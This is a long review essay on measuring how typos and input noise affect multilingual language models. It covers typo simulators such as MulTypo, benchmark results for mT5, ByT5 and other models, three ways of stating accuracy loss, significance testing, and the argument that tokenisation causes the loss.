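1. It multiplies the number of words by the requested typo rate and rounds the result. A 20-word sentence at 10% gets two typos.
2. It picks a word at random, favouring longer ones.
3. It picks a letter in that word, favouring later ones.
4. It picks one of four operations. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%.
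5. It makes the change, halves the word's chance of being picked again, and returns to step 2 until it has made enough typos or too many attempts have failed.

The probability of picking a word in step 2 depends on the square root of its length:

P(word) = √(length of the word) / sum of √(length) over all words

In a text with one four-letter word and one nine-letter word, the square roots of the lengths are 2 and 3, so the shorter word is picked with probability 2/5 (40%) and the longer one with probability 3/5 (60%). If the probability were proportional to length, the longer word would get 9/13 (69%). The square root makes long words more likely to be picked without concentrating nearly all the typos in them. If the first typo lands in the longer word, its weight falls from 3 to 1.5, and the shorter word has a 57% chance of getting the next one.

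In step 3, the first letter has a weight of 0, so it is never picked. The weights then rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In a five-letter word, the chances for the second to fifth letters are about 17%, 22%, 28% and 33%. Zhao and colleagues chose these weights because errors at the start of a word are rare. However, Baba and Suzuki found that typists tend to notice and fix errors at the end of a word too, so the weights may suit raw typing better than messages that people have checked before sending.

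The keyboard layout limits the errors each operation can produce. A replacement uses the key immediately to the left or right in the same row, so on an English keyboard "e" can become "w" or "r" but never "d". Two letters can be swapped only if different hands type them, because typists usually swap letters when one hand gets ahead of the other. "Form" can become "from", since the right hand types "o" and the left hand types "r", but no two letters of "were" can be swapped, because the left hand types them all. For languages other than English, Zhao and colleagues assumed that typists divide the keyboard between their hands at the same place.

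MulTypo never alters numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three" and "million". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the noise slightly less realistic, but they wanted wrong answers to reflect trouble with typos rather than a changed quantity in the question.

A low typo rate is close to the noise rate, but a high one exceeds it because a word can get more than one typo. At a typo rate of 70%, for example, seven typos in a ten-word sentence may fall on only five or six words. A researcher who simulates errors can set their exact number, but still has to count the altered words to find the noise rate.

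### What people thought of MulTypo's errors

To find out whether the errors looked human, Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with a naive generator that uses the same four operations but ignores the keyboard. At least 15 people in each language read 30 sentences, 15 from each program, and judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. Each set of 15 had five sentences at each of three typo rates: 10%, 40% and 70%. In the main text, Zhao and colleagues describe ratings in seven languages, but their table of results has twelve:

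| Language | MulTypo: judged natural, out of 15 | Naive generator: judged natural, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 10.20 | 4.87 |
| English | 10.00 | 4.79 |
| German | 8.93 | 5.27 |
| French | 9.60 | 6.67 |
| Hindi | 9.40 | 6.67 |
| Bengali | 8.87 | 6.20 |
| Hebrew | 9.93 | 7.60 |
| Greek | 8.07 | 5.93 |
| Russian | 9.67 | 7.67 |
| Georgian | 8.87 | 7.27 |
| Tamil | 6.13 | 5.07 |
| Arabic | 6.00 | 6.60 |

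MulTypo did significantly better than the naive generator in eleven languages. In Arabic, the naive generator did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MulTypo may miss something specific to Arabic.

The instructions probably helped MulTypo, because they defined natural typos as those people make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent-key errors as an example, which closely matches MulTypo's own rules. Many raters also did not know the language well. Nine of the 15 for Georgian were non-native speakers with basic skills, as were eight of the 15 for each of Armenian and Bengali. The ratings are good evidence that MulTypo's errors look more like keyboard slips than random letter changes do, but weaker evidence that they match the errors in real messages, because nobody compared the two. Even in English, raters judged a third of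 MulTypo's sentences unnatural, partly because two of the three typo rates were so high.

### Whether realism changes the result

A more realistic simulator is worth using only if it changes the conclusions about models. Zhao and colleagues argue that it does, because models perform better on realistic typos than on unrealistic ones, possibly because similar ones appeared in their pretraining data. They tested Gemma-3-4B, a small generative model from Google, with typos from the naive generator, WikiTypo's mined dictionary and MulTypo. They used English, German, French and Hindi versions of five tasks: inference (XNLI), questions about a passage (Belebele), exam questions (MMMLU), school mathematics (MGSM) and translation (Flores200).

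| Typo rate | Source of typos | XNLI | Belebele | MMMLU | MGSM | Flores200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | naive | 56.25 | 74.83 | 35.73 | 46.90 | 35.47 |
| 10% | WikiTypo | 57.65 | 73.07 | 37.80 | 53.30 | 35.20 |
| 10% | MulTypo | 55.83 | 76.58 | 43.43 | 53.80 | 35.35 |
| 40% | naive | 48.83 | 63.20 | 33.20 | 26.00 | 30.16 |
| 40% | WikiTypo | 50.20 | 63.62 | 33.90 | 36.20 | 28.12 |
| 40% | MulTypo | 49.30 | 64.90 | 37.52 | 42.70 | 31.39 |
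| 70% | naive | 40.67 | 56.20 | 30.62 | 12.00 | 24.21 |
| 70% | WikiTypo | 38.80 | 52.65 | 30.45 | 16.40 | 22.47 |
| 70% | MulTypo | 43.20 | 61.85 | 31.27 | 38.80 | 29.68 |

MulTypo is usually the mildest of the three noise sources, with the highest score in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues write that its results generally lie between those of the other two, but this is true in only two comparisons.

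This ranking doesn't fit the explanation that models cope well with realistic errors because they have seen them before. WikiTypo's errors come from real people, yet the model scored lower on them than on MulTypo's in 13 of the 15 comparisons. At a typo rate of 70%, WikiTypo's errors were the most harmful of the three in every task except mathematics. This may be partly because WikiTypo sometimes replaces a word with another of different meaning, as Zhao and colleagues point out, whereas a keyboard slip usually leaves most of the word in place. A test set with only MulTypo's errors could therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

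The effect of the source depends on the task. On XNLI, the three sources differed by less than 2 points at typo rates of 10% and 40%, and by 4.4 points at 70%. Raising the rate from 10% to 70% had a much larger effect, between 12.6 and 18.9 points. This is consistent with the conclusion of Náplava and colleagues that the amount of noise matters more than its type. Zhao and colleagues also compared MulTypo with the naive generator on another model, Qwen3-4B, and found no significant difference on XNLI at any of the three rates.

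Mathematics gave a very different result. At a typo rate of 70%, Gemma scored 38.80 with MulTypo's typos and only 12.00 with naive ones. Much of this difference may arise because MulTypo protects numbers. Zhao and colleagues say the naive generator uses the same four operations without the keyboard rules, but they do not mention whether it protects numbers. If a typo changes a number in a maths problem, the expected answer may no longer be correct, however well the model copes with typos.

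Simulated noise can also exaggerate a loss because there is too much of it. For *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021), three people retyped English questions without seeing what they were typing, so they couldn't correct themselves. The team also made a simulated version by giving each word a 25% chance of having a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard and adding some common misspellings. About 7% of the words were wrong in the retyped questions and 24% in the simulated ones. BERT's F1 fell from 84.66 on the clean questions to 81.84 on the retyped ones and 73.64 on the simulated ones.

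The simulated noise produced a gap of 11.0 points, compared with 2.8 for real typing. Most of the difference comes from the amount of noise, since the gap for each percent of wrong words was similar, at 0.46 points with simulated noise and 0.38 with real typing. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining, lost 0.31 points per percent with simulated noise and 0.14 with real typing, so the kind of error mattered too for this model. The typo rates of 40% and 70% are also far higher than the rate in the retyped questions, where people who could not see their own text got about one word in fourteen wrong.

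Researchers can also test whether simulated errors resemble real ones by training a model on them. Belinkov and Bisk found that none of the translation models they trained only on artificial noise did well on real errors. Náplava and colleagues had more success with KaziText, which simulates a much richer set of errors. On 2,223 sentences that users had typed into a Czech translation service, a model trained only on clean text scored 43.3 BLEU and one trained partly on KaziText's noise scored 47.0. When people corrected the sentences first, the two models scored 50.9 and 50.5. KaziText's errors were thus similar enough to real ones that training on them recovered about half of the loss.

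### Phones and autocorrect

Neither simulator models typing on a phone. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects error rates from earlier typing studies. In 5,140 recordings of people using Google's phone keyboard without autocorrect or other smart features, wrong letters were the most common error, at 1.78%, followed by extra letters at 0.97%, missing letters at 0.94% and swapped letters at 0.08%. Swaps made up about one error in 50, but MulTypo chooses a swap more than a quarter of the time. Its typos would be a poor imitation of those in phone messages, even if they look realistic to people who imagine a physical keyboard.

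The mix of errors also depends on who is typing. In a study of 15 people aged 67 to 89, missing letters were the most common error, at 10.8%. People with Parkinson's disease often typed extra letters, probably because a trembling finger touched the screen twice.

Autocorrect can change the kind of error people make even where it doesn't reduce the number. In the recordings that Shi and colleagues used, people with autocorrect left 3.39% of their keystrokes wrong, and people without it left 3.44% wrong. The comparison is rough, since only 148 recordings involved autocorrect and the two groups were different people. A wrong correction replaces a typo with a valid word that the writer did not intend. A keyboard simulator without autocorrect mostly produces strings that are not words, so its test sets probably contain too few real-word errors to represent phone users.

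### Chinese, Japanese and Korean typing

MulTypo does not support Chinese, because people usually type the sound of a word in Latin letters (pinyin) and then choose the characters from a list. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people retype Chinese test sentences this way on computers, quickly and without making corrections. In a sample of 240 sentences, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word from the list and 44% from typing the wrong letters. One person abbreviated 要尽力 ("must do one's best") to its initials, *yjl*, and got 药剂量 ("dose of medicine"), an error that no rule about neighbouring keys would produce.

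Si and colleagues compared these sentences with ones in which a program replaced single characters with others that sound the same. Two judges found the retyped sentence more plausible 87.5% of the time. People tend to get a whole word wrong, whereas the program often changed only one of its characters. A better simulator would have to imitate both the typing and the choice from the list.

Japanese typing has a similar conversion step, which can turn a small typing slip into a larger error. For example, a typist who enters *sanak* instead of *sanka* gets the meaningless 三亜k instead of 参加 ("participation"). *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* simulates errors in both typing and conversion. The study tested eleven generative models on 384 multiple-choice questions, with 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question altered. Replacing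 keys lowered average accuracy by 6.7 points, swapping keys by 4.7, and choosing a wrong word with the same sound by only 0.4.

In Korean, each written syllable is a block of two or more letters, so an error can change part of a block or break it apart. Lee and Lee simulated five types of error, which covered 96.2% of a set of 729,755 errors that people had made when typing or dictating. Simulated errors inside syllables lowered accuracy on exam questions by up to 10 points, while deleted spaces, the most common error people made, made little difference.

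Neither study applied the same amount of noise to every type of error, so the large differences they seem to show between types may partly reflect the amount of noise. In the Japanese study, a word could become a wrong homophone only if it was on a prepared list, so the homophone questions probably had fewer errors. In the Korean study, the highest level altered 25% of the syllables or deleted 25% of the spaces, but there are fewer spaces to delete. Lee and Lee's example sentence has eleven syllables and three spaces. The fairest comparison is between replaced and swapped keys in Japanese, since both could affect the same words. The gaps there were 6.7 and 4.7 points, so the type of error still made a difference at a similar noise rate, but a much smaller one than the contrast with homophones suggests.

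## Three ways to state the loss: points, percentages and errors

Researchers compare a model's scores on clean and noisy input in three ways, and the choice can change which model, task or language seems to lose most.

A model's score on noisy text doesn't show how much accuracy the noise took away, because it also depends on how good the model is at the task. In the XNLI experiments by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, mT5-3B averaged 80.90% on noisy text, while mBERT averaged 77.07% on clean text. mT5-3B would therefore rank above mBERT on noisy text even if typos didn't lower mBERT's accuracy at all. A company choosing a model may want that ranking, since it cares how many users get the right answer, but a researcher measuring the harm from typos also needs the clean scores.

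The same problem came up earlier in image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) subtracts a network's error rate on clean images from its error rate on corrupted ones, then divides the result by the same difference for AlexNet, an early network. By this measure, robustness declined from AlexNet to ResNet, a later and more accurate network.

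### The formulas and the case for each

The absolute gap is simply the clean score minus the noisy score. The other two measures are ratios:

relative drop = (clean score − noisy score) / clean score

error ratio = (100 − noisy score) / (100 − clean score)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the absolute gap is 5 points, the relative drop is 5.6%, and the error ratio is 1.5, because errors per 100 inputs rise from 10 to 15.

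Cooper Stickland et al. and Aliakbarzadeh et al. report the loss as an absolute gap in points. The best argument for this measure is that it converts directly into a number of errors, since a gap of 5 points means 50 more wrong answers per 1,000 inputs, whatever the clean score was. The absolute gap is also the easiest of the three measures to check.

Zhao and colleagues and Altıntaş and colleagues both report relative drops. Altıntaş and colleagues do so to compare models with different clean scores fairly. A model that scores 40 can lose at most 40 points, so a small drop in points may still be a large share of its score. The relative drop also suits measures such as BLEU, which have no natural error rate. Readers need to check the sign, because Zhao and colleagues use a negative percentage for a loss when they compare model sizes but for a gain when they compare languages. For example,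 Gemma's "−2.0%" for English means that its average score rose from 56.4 to 57.5 when they added typos.

The relative drop has a weakness: it treats zero as the worst possible score. Random guessing among XNLI's three labels gets about 33% right, so a model that falls from 80% to 70% loses 12.5% of its score but about 21% of its advantage over guessing. Altıntaş and colleagues reduce the differences in clean scores by choosing easy questions that more than 70% of their models answered correctly.

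The error ratio comes from Náplava and colleagues, who call it a multiplicative factor of errors and report it alongside relative scores. It is most useful for systems that are nearly always right. If accuracy falls from 99% to 92%, the loss is 7 points, but the system makes eight times as many errors. On Czech text with the errors of language learners, the team's system made about 20 times as many errors in finding the dictionary form of a word, and about 8 times as many in identifying parts of speech. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) divides the rise in the error rate by the clean error rate, which equals the error ratio minus one.

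The error ratio is undefined if a model makes no errors on clean text, and unstable if it makes only a few. For accuracy, 100 minus the score is the percentage of wrong answers, but for F1 it is the number of wrong and missed labels as a percentage of all wrong, missed and correct labels, with the correct ones counted twice. With F1, the ratio therefore still shows how far the model has moved from a perfect score, but it is not a ratio of error counts.

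### The same gap can favour either model

The three measures are closely related. If c is the clean score and g is the absolute gap, then

relative drop = g / c

error ratio = 1 + g / (100 − c)

When two models have the same gap, the more accurate one therefore always has the smaller relative drop and the larger error ratio. The smallest and largest mT5 models come close to this case on XNLI:

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Absolute gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
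|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-300M | 69.08 | 64.60 | 4.48 | 6.5% | 1.14 |
| mT5-13B | 87.25 | 82.88 | 4.37 | 5.0% | 1.34 |

The two models lose nearly the same number of points. The larger model looks more robust by relative drop, and the smaller one by error ratio. Both results are correct, because noise removed a smaller share of the larger model's correct answers but increased its wrong answers by about a third.

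The order of tasks can change too. These are mBERT's average results in the same study:

| Task | Clean | Noisy | Absolute gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 77.07 | 70.60 | 6.47 | 8.4% | 1.28 |
| Entity recognition (WikiANN) | 90.17 | 86.29 | 3.87 | 4.3% | 1.39 |
| Intent classification (SNIPS) | 98.74 | 98.01 | 0.72 | 0.7% | 1.58 |

Inference has the largest absolute gap and relative drop but the smallest error ratio. Intent classification shows the reverse pattern. Its absolute gap is small, but mBERT misclassified 167 noisy requests across the six languages, compared with 106 of the 8,400 clean ones. The three test sets also differ in the amount and kind of noise, so no single column is enough to tell which task is most sensitive to it.

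Comparisons between languages also depend on the measure. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested XLM-R on slot labelling in MultiATIS++, noise lowered its F1 from 96.0 to 82.2 in English and from 42.9 to 38.2 in Hindi. English lost far more points than Hindi (13.8 against 4.7), but the relative drops are fairly close, at 14.4% and 11.0%. The error ratios are far apart again, at about 4.5 for English and 1.1 for Hindi.

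The choice of measure also affects whether larger models look more robust. Zhao and colleagues conclude that they do, based on relative drops at a typo rate of 10%. Their table gives the noisy scores and the percentages, from which one can work out the approximate gaps in points, assuming each percentage applies to the average score:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
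| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

In Gemma and OLMo, the relative drop shrinks steadily with size, but the smallest and largest models lose about the same number of points. The relative drop shrinks mainly because the larger models start from a higher score. It is probably the better measure here, since the small OLMo model averages only about 18 on clean text and has few points to lose. But a reader could easily and wrongly take a smaller relative drop to mean that typos cause larger models fewer extra failures.

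When two models have similar clean scores, the three measures usually agree on which is more robust. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) compared mT5 with the byte-level ByT5 at the same size of 1.23 billion parameters. Without training either model on noise, they deleted each character of the XNLI test pairs with a probability of 10%. mT5 fell by 18.3 points from 81.1, and ByT5 by 11.4 points from 79.7. The relative drops are 22.6% and 14.3%, and the error ratios are 1.97 and 1.56, so ByT5 did better by all three measures. Studies that compare robustness can make such agreement more likely by choosing models with similar clean scores.

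### The low mT5 scores on WikiANN

The clean scores differ most in the WikiANN results of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues:

| Model | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Absolute gap | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.17 | 86.29 | 3.87 | 4.3% | 1.39 |
| XLM-R | 88.23 | 84.80 | 3.43 | 3.9% | 1.29 |
| mT5-13B | 45.20 | 43.26 | 1.94 | 4.3% | 1.04 |

mT5-13B lost just over half as many points as XLM-R, and the study counts this as part of the evidence that mT5 models are the most robust. But the relative drop was slightly smaller for XLM-R (3.9%) than for mT5-13B (4.3%). That difference is too small to prove much, but mT5's apparent advantage on this task disappears when the loss is measured as a relative drop.

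The error ratio is even less useful here, as it is for any model that gets about half the task wrong on clean text. mT5-13B makes so many errors on clean text that the extra errors from noise hardly change the ratio. BLOOM had the largest absolute gap of the nine models, 8.32 points over English, Spanish and French, and a relative drop of 14.3%. Yet its error ratio was only 1.20, compared with 1.29 for XLM-R in the same three languages.

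No formula can settle why mT5's clean scores are so low. Xue and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 on WikiANN, and their scores are far higher at every size:

| mT5 size | Aliakbarzadeh, all test languages in training | Xue, all test languages in training | Xue, English only in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | 38.10 | 86.4 | 50.5 |
| 580M | 48.29 | 88.2 | 55.7 |
| 1.2B | 52.61 | 89.7 | 58.5 |
| 3.7B | 48.79 | 91.3 | 65.5 |
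| 13B | 45.20 | 92.2 | 69.2 |

The two studies averaged over different languages, but this is unlikely to explain differences of 37 to 48 points. Even the models given labelled examples only in English did better than those given labelled examples in every language tested.

The most likely explanation is the training recipe. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used one recipe for all nine models on WikiANN, but adjusted it to the model on the other two datasets. On WikiANN they made at most 6,250 updates (two passes through 100,000 sentences in batches of 32) at a learning rate of 0.0003. Xue and colleagues made 262,144 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 and kept the version that did best on validation data. Their scores also rise steadily with model size, whereas Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model scores below three smaller ones.

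Undertraining may not fully explain the mT5 models' low scores. On the clean WikiANN sentences, both encoders score higher in German than in English, but all five mT5 models score much lower in German. mT5-13B, for example, scores 32.40 in German and 52.63 in English. This could reflect a fault in how the mT5 models received or produced the tags.

Whatever the cause, these results are weak evidence of how well a properly trained mT5 resists typos in names. A model can only lose entities it found in the clean text, and these models missed or mislabelled many of the entities there. The ones they did find may also have been the easy ones, which they would be more likely to recognise despite a typo. The XNLI and SNIPS results don't have this problem, and mT5-13B has smaller absolute gaps than either encoder on both.

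### When a gap could be chance

A test set is a sample of the sentences users might write, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, says researchers usually report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better, without testing whether chance could explain the difference. He reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among all 36 pairs of models. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also rank nine models, but without significance tests.

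The right test for a clean and a noisy score is a paired one, because both come from the same sentences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with the variance of a difference, which for this case is

Var(clean − noisy) = Var(clean) + Var(noisy) − 2 × Cov(clean, noisy)

A model that gets the clean version of a sentence right usually gets the noisy version right too. The covariance between the two scores is therefore positive, and subtracting it makes the gap more certain than if the scores came from unrelated sentences. In Wang's example of two models and 164 programming problems, with accuracy around 50%, an unpaired test needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level, while a paired test needs about 8.

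For right-or-wrong answers, the exact McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the change in accuracy. It counts only the sentences where noise turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If noise had no overall effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that the same number of coin tosses would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed.

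In a SNIPS test set of 1,400 requests, each request is worth 0.07 points. In German, mT5-13B scored 99.21% on clean requests and 98.86% on noisy ones, a gap of 0.35 points, or a net loss of five requests. This gap would be the strongest evidence of a real loss if only five answers changed, all from right to wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If seven answers became wrong and two became right, the gap would be the same, but the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.18. The error ratio makes the same loss seem serious, because errors rose from 11 to 16, a ratio of about 1.45.

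The exact test matters with so few changes, because the common normal approximation would give a probability of about 0.03 for five changes in one direction and make the result look significant.

With six changes in one direction, the exact probability falls to 0.03. A SNIPS gap of five requests or fewer therefore can't be significant in a single language, however the individual answers changed. This applies to 18 of the 50 gaps that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues report for SNIPS. Noise probably still harms intent classification, because 49 of the 50 gaps are positive and the other is zero, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the differences between models on this task are mostly too small to rank them. For example, the average gap is 0.27 points for mT5-3B and 0.34 for mT5-13B, a difference of six requests out of 8,400.

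Those 8,400 requests are also the same 1,400 requests in six languages, and a request that is hard in German is probably hard in French too. For such cases, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group instead of counting each one as independent evidence.

On XNLI, by contrast, the sampling of sentences can't explain a loss as large as mBERT's English gap of 10.61 points. Even the unpaired formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9.0 to 12.2 points, and a paired formula would probably give a narrower one.

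F1 can't be tested by counting sentences in this way, because it depends on labels from the whole test set. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which draws sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new one, then recalculates clean and noisy F1 on those same sentences. After thousands of draws, the spread of the gaps between clean and noisy F1 shows how uncertain the original gap was. Altıntaş and colleagues used 10,000 draws for their relative drops and also ran paired tests between models.

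### Averaging runs or choosing one

Fine-tuning the same model twice gives slightly different results because a random seed determines things such as the order of the training examples. A good estimate needs to cover both this variation and the variation from the choice of questions. Wang points out that testing repeatedly on the same questions shows only the first.

Cooper Stickland and colleagues averaged five runs, which evens out lucky and unlucky ones, but their tables don't show how much the results varied. Náplava and colleagues reported standard deviations as well as averages.

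Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues kept only the run with the best clean score, which can exaggerate the gap between clean and noisy scores. They trained each model three times on SNIPS. If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of three runs lies about 0.85 standard deviations above it. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, that would be about 0.25 points, a third of mBERT's whole gap on SNIPS. The gap widens if the chosen run was lucky on the clean test sentences, but less so if it was better at the task, because it would then usually score higher on noisy text too. The bias should be small if the team chose the runs on separate validation data, as their wording suggests but doesn't quite establish.

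### What an average covers

Many headline figures are averages over several languages and tasks, and they are only comparable if they cover the same ones. In the overall ranking of Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, XLM-R has an average gap of 3.29 points, mBERT 3.58 and Falcon 3.67, so Falcon looks the least robust of the three. But the encoders' averages include Hindi and Turkish, where their gaps are small, and Falcon's doesn't. Over the four languages that all three models share, the order changes:

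| Model | Published average gap | Average gap in English, German, Spanish and French |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 3.29 | 3.66 |
| Falcon-7B | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| mBERT | 3.58 | 4.20 |

XLM-R and Falcon are now level, and mBERT is last.

Averaging absolute gaps over tasks also gives most weight to the task with the largest gaps. Inference accounts for 58% of mBERT's total gap across the three tasks, and intent classification for less than 7%. If mBERT's intent gap doubled, the average over the three tasks would rise by only 0.24 points. This weighting might suit someone who cares about the total number of failures across equal amounts of each task, but it would not suit the maker of a voice assistant, whose users make requests and don't ask whether one sentence entails another.

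Readers can also use the results by language to check the averages. For XLM-R on noisy MultiATIS++ slot labelling, the summary table of Cooper Stickland and colleagues gives an average F1 of 62.3, but the five languages in their detailed table average 64.3. The loss from noise is therefore 9.2 points in the first table and 7.2 in the second. mBERT's noisy slot-labelling averages also differ by 2 points between the tables, while the clean averages match. One of the noisy scores by language may be wrong, so the comparison of English and Hindi slot labelling above also needs some caution.

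### One noise rate or a curve

Every measure so far compares clean text with text at a single noise rate. Náplava and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested several rates. When a study does this, plotting the score against the noise rate lets readers find the loss at whatever rate their own users produce.

A curve can also reveal differences that a test at a single rate would miss. Qwen's XNLI score hardly changes at a typo rate of 10% but falls at higher rates, so testing only at 10% would make the model look unaffected by typos. The curves of two systems can also cross, in which case the better system depends on how carefully its users type. Náplava and colleagues found that systems trained on noisy text, or supplied with a program that corrects the input, do slightly worse than ordinary systems on clean text but overtake them at some share of edited tokens below about 5%.

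Plotting the loss as a curve takes more work, because each extra noise rate needs its own test set and its own check that the labels still fit. For most purposes, testing at two or three rates within the range that real users produce would be more informative than testing only at 70%.

### What a sound report would include

Reporting both the clean and noisy scores matters more than choosing among the three formulas, because readers can calculate any of the measures from those scores. They can also see whether a gap narrowed because the noisy score rose or the clean score fell. To interpret the scores, readers need to know how many words the noise altered, whether people checked the labels, and how much the result could vary by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* suggests a table of paired differences with standard errors, confidence intervals and the correlation between the two sets of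 scores. A robustness study could use the same format to compare one model's clean and noisy runs instead of two different models.

None of the studies of fine-tuned multilingual models supplies everything. For mBERT on English XNLI, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues provide the following:

| What a reader needs | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Clean and noisy scores | 82.55 and 71.94 |
| Actual noise rate | 14% of words, about 3.8 per pair |
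| Check that the labels still fit | none |
| Paired test or confidence interval | none |
| Variation between training runs | none; the better of two runs |
| Results by language | yes, for six languages |

Cooper Stickland and colleagues do better on the label check and the number of runs, but they report only the noise rate they requested. The missing paired test would be the easiest gap to fill, because it needs no new experiments, only a record of whether the model was right on the clean and noisy versions of each test sentence.

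## The case that tokenisation causes the loss

Some researchers think typos lower accuracy mainly because the tokeniser splits misspelled words into unfamiliar pieces. Xue and colleagues argue that a typo can completely change the tokens that represent a word and so lead to a wrong prediction. Godey, Castagné and colleagues write in *MANTa* (2022) that this change in tokens makes it hard for a model to treat the correct and misspelled word alike. If this view is right, models that read single bytes should lose less accuracy than models that read subwords.

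### One misspelling in two kinds of model

mBERT learned its vector for "doctor" during pretraining from the sentences that contained the word. The pieces it gets for "doctro", "doc" and "##tro", also occur in other words, so the model has to work out from them and the rest of the sentence that the writer meant a doctor.

ByT5's input changes much less, because only the last two letters swap places. But ByT5 has no vector for "doctor" even when the word is spelled correctly, and has to build it from its letters. Xue and colleagues suspect that this is why ByT5 needs a deep encoder, which can act as a "soft lexicon" that links spellings to meanings. Similar spellings may then lead to similar meanings, but they can't always do so, because a good model has to keep "form" and "from" apart even though they also differ only by a swap of two letters.

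*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measures how much the tokens change when noise is added to the text. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one, then divides by the length of the clean sequence. At a noise level of 0.1, this ratio for five tokenisers was 0.09 to 0.11 with word noise and 0.66 to 0.86 with character noise, or six to ten times as high.

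Much of that difference probably arises because letter-level noise changes more words. Altering one letter in ten at random changes about 41% of five-letter words, while altering one word in ten changes only 10%. If the noise levels are defined this way, each misspelled word requires about two token edits and each altered word about one, so misspellings disturb the tokens more per word, but by a factor closer to two than ten.

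### ByT5 and mT5

ByT5 provided the early multilingual evidence. Xue and colleagues based it on mT5 and pretrained it on the same collection of web text. Besides deleting 10% of the characters in XNLI, they tried four other kinds of noise:

- repeated letters, where each character had a 20% chance of being followed by one to three copies of itself
- spaced capitals, where "an owl" became "A N O W L"
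- upper case throughout
- random case, where each letter became a capital or a small letter by chance

They fine-tuned both models on English pairs and tested them in many languages. In one version of the experiment only the test pairs were noisy, and in the other the fine-tuning pairs had the same kind of noise. The table gives the points each model lost from its clean score:

| Noise | mT5, noise only in test | ByT5, noise only in test | mT5, noise also in fine-tuning | ByT5, noise also in fine-tuning |
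|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted characters | 18.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Repeated letters | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Spaced capitals | 34.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 8.7 |
| Upper case | 8.1 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Random case | 19.2 | 5.9 | 25.7 | 1.5 |

Noise lowered ByT5's scores less than mT5's in every comparison. It also did so on a question-answering test with noise in both the fine-tuning and test data, where randomising the case of letters lowered ByT5's F1 by 0.2 points and mT5's by 14.3.

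The upper-case result doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument. "D" and "d" are different bytes, so "DOCTOR" and "doctor" have no bytes in common, yet ByT5 lost only 1.7 points. It had probably learned which capital goes with each small letter, and that short list applies to every word. mT5 would have to learn the match separately for many tokens. Reading bytes may therefore help partly by making some kinds of noise easier to learn, even noise that changes every byte of a word.

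Of the five types of noise, deleted characters are the closest to ordinary typos. With these, ByT5's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 2.0 after both models were trained on noisy text, so most of mT5's extra loss came from not having been trained on the fragments its tokeniser makes from noisy words. With random case, however, mT5's loss rose from 19.2 points to 25.7 after training on noisy text, perhaps because what it learned from scrambled English tokens did not carry over to other languages.

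mT5 and ByT5 differ in more than their tokenisers. At this size, mT5 uses 42% of its parameters for its vocabulary, while ByT5 uses nearly all of its parameters for its layers. ByT5 has 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and mT5 has 24 of each. Xue and colleagues trained an mT5 with ByT5's layer counts, which scored 0.4 points higher on clean XNLI than the standard mT5, but they report no noise results for it. ByT5 was also pretrained on about a quarter as much text as mT5, which makes its results more impressive.

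Because ByT5 reads bytes, it took 6.4 to 9.5 times as long as mT5 to process XNLI pairs, and about 33% longer to pretrain. Its XNLI score on clean text was also 1.4 points lower at this size. If both models' losses grow in proportion to the noise, ByT5 overtakes mT5 when about 2% of characters are missing, which would affect roughly one five-letter word in ten. For users who omit fewer characters, mT5 would be faster and slightly more accurate.

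### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

Altıntaş and colleagues designed TokSuite to remove most of these other differences. They trained fourteen language models with the same architecture and training settings, each with a different existing tokeniser. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary. The models trained on documents in the same order, from a mix that was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

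The researchers also merged the fourteen vocabularies into one list and gave each string a single starting vector, so two models whose vocabularies both contain "doctor" began training with the same vector for it.

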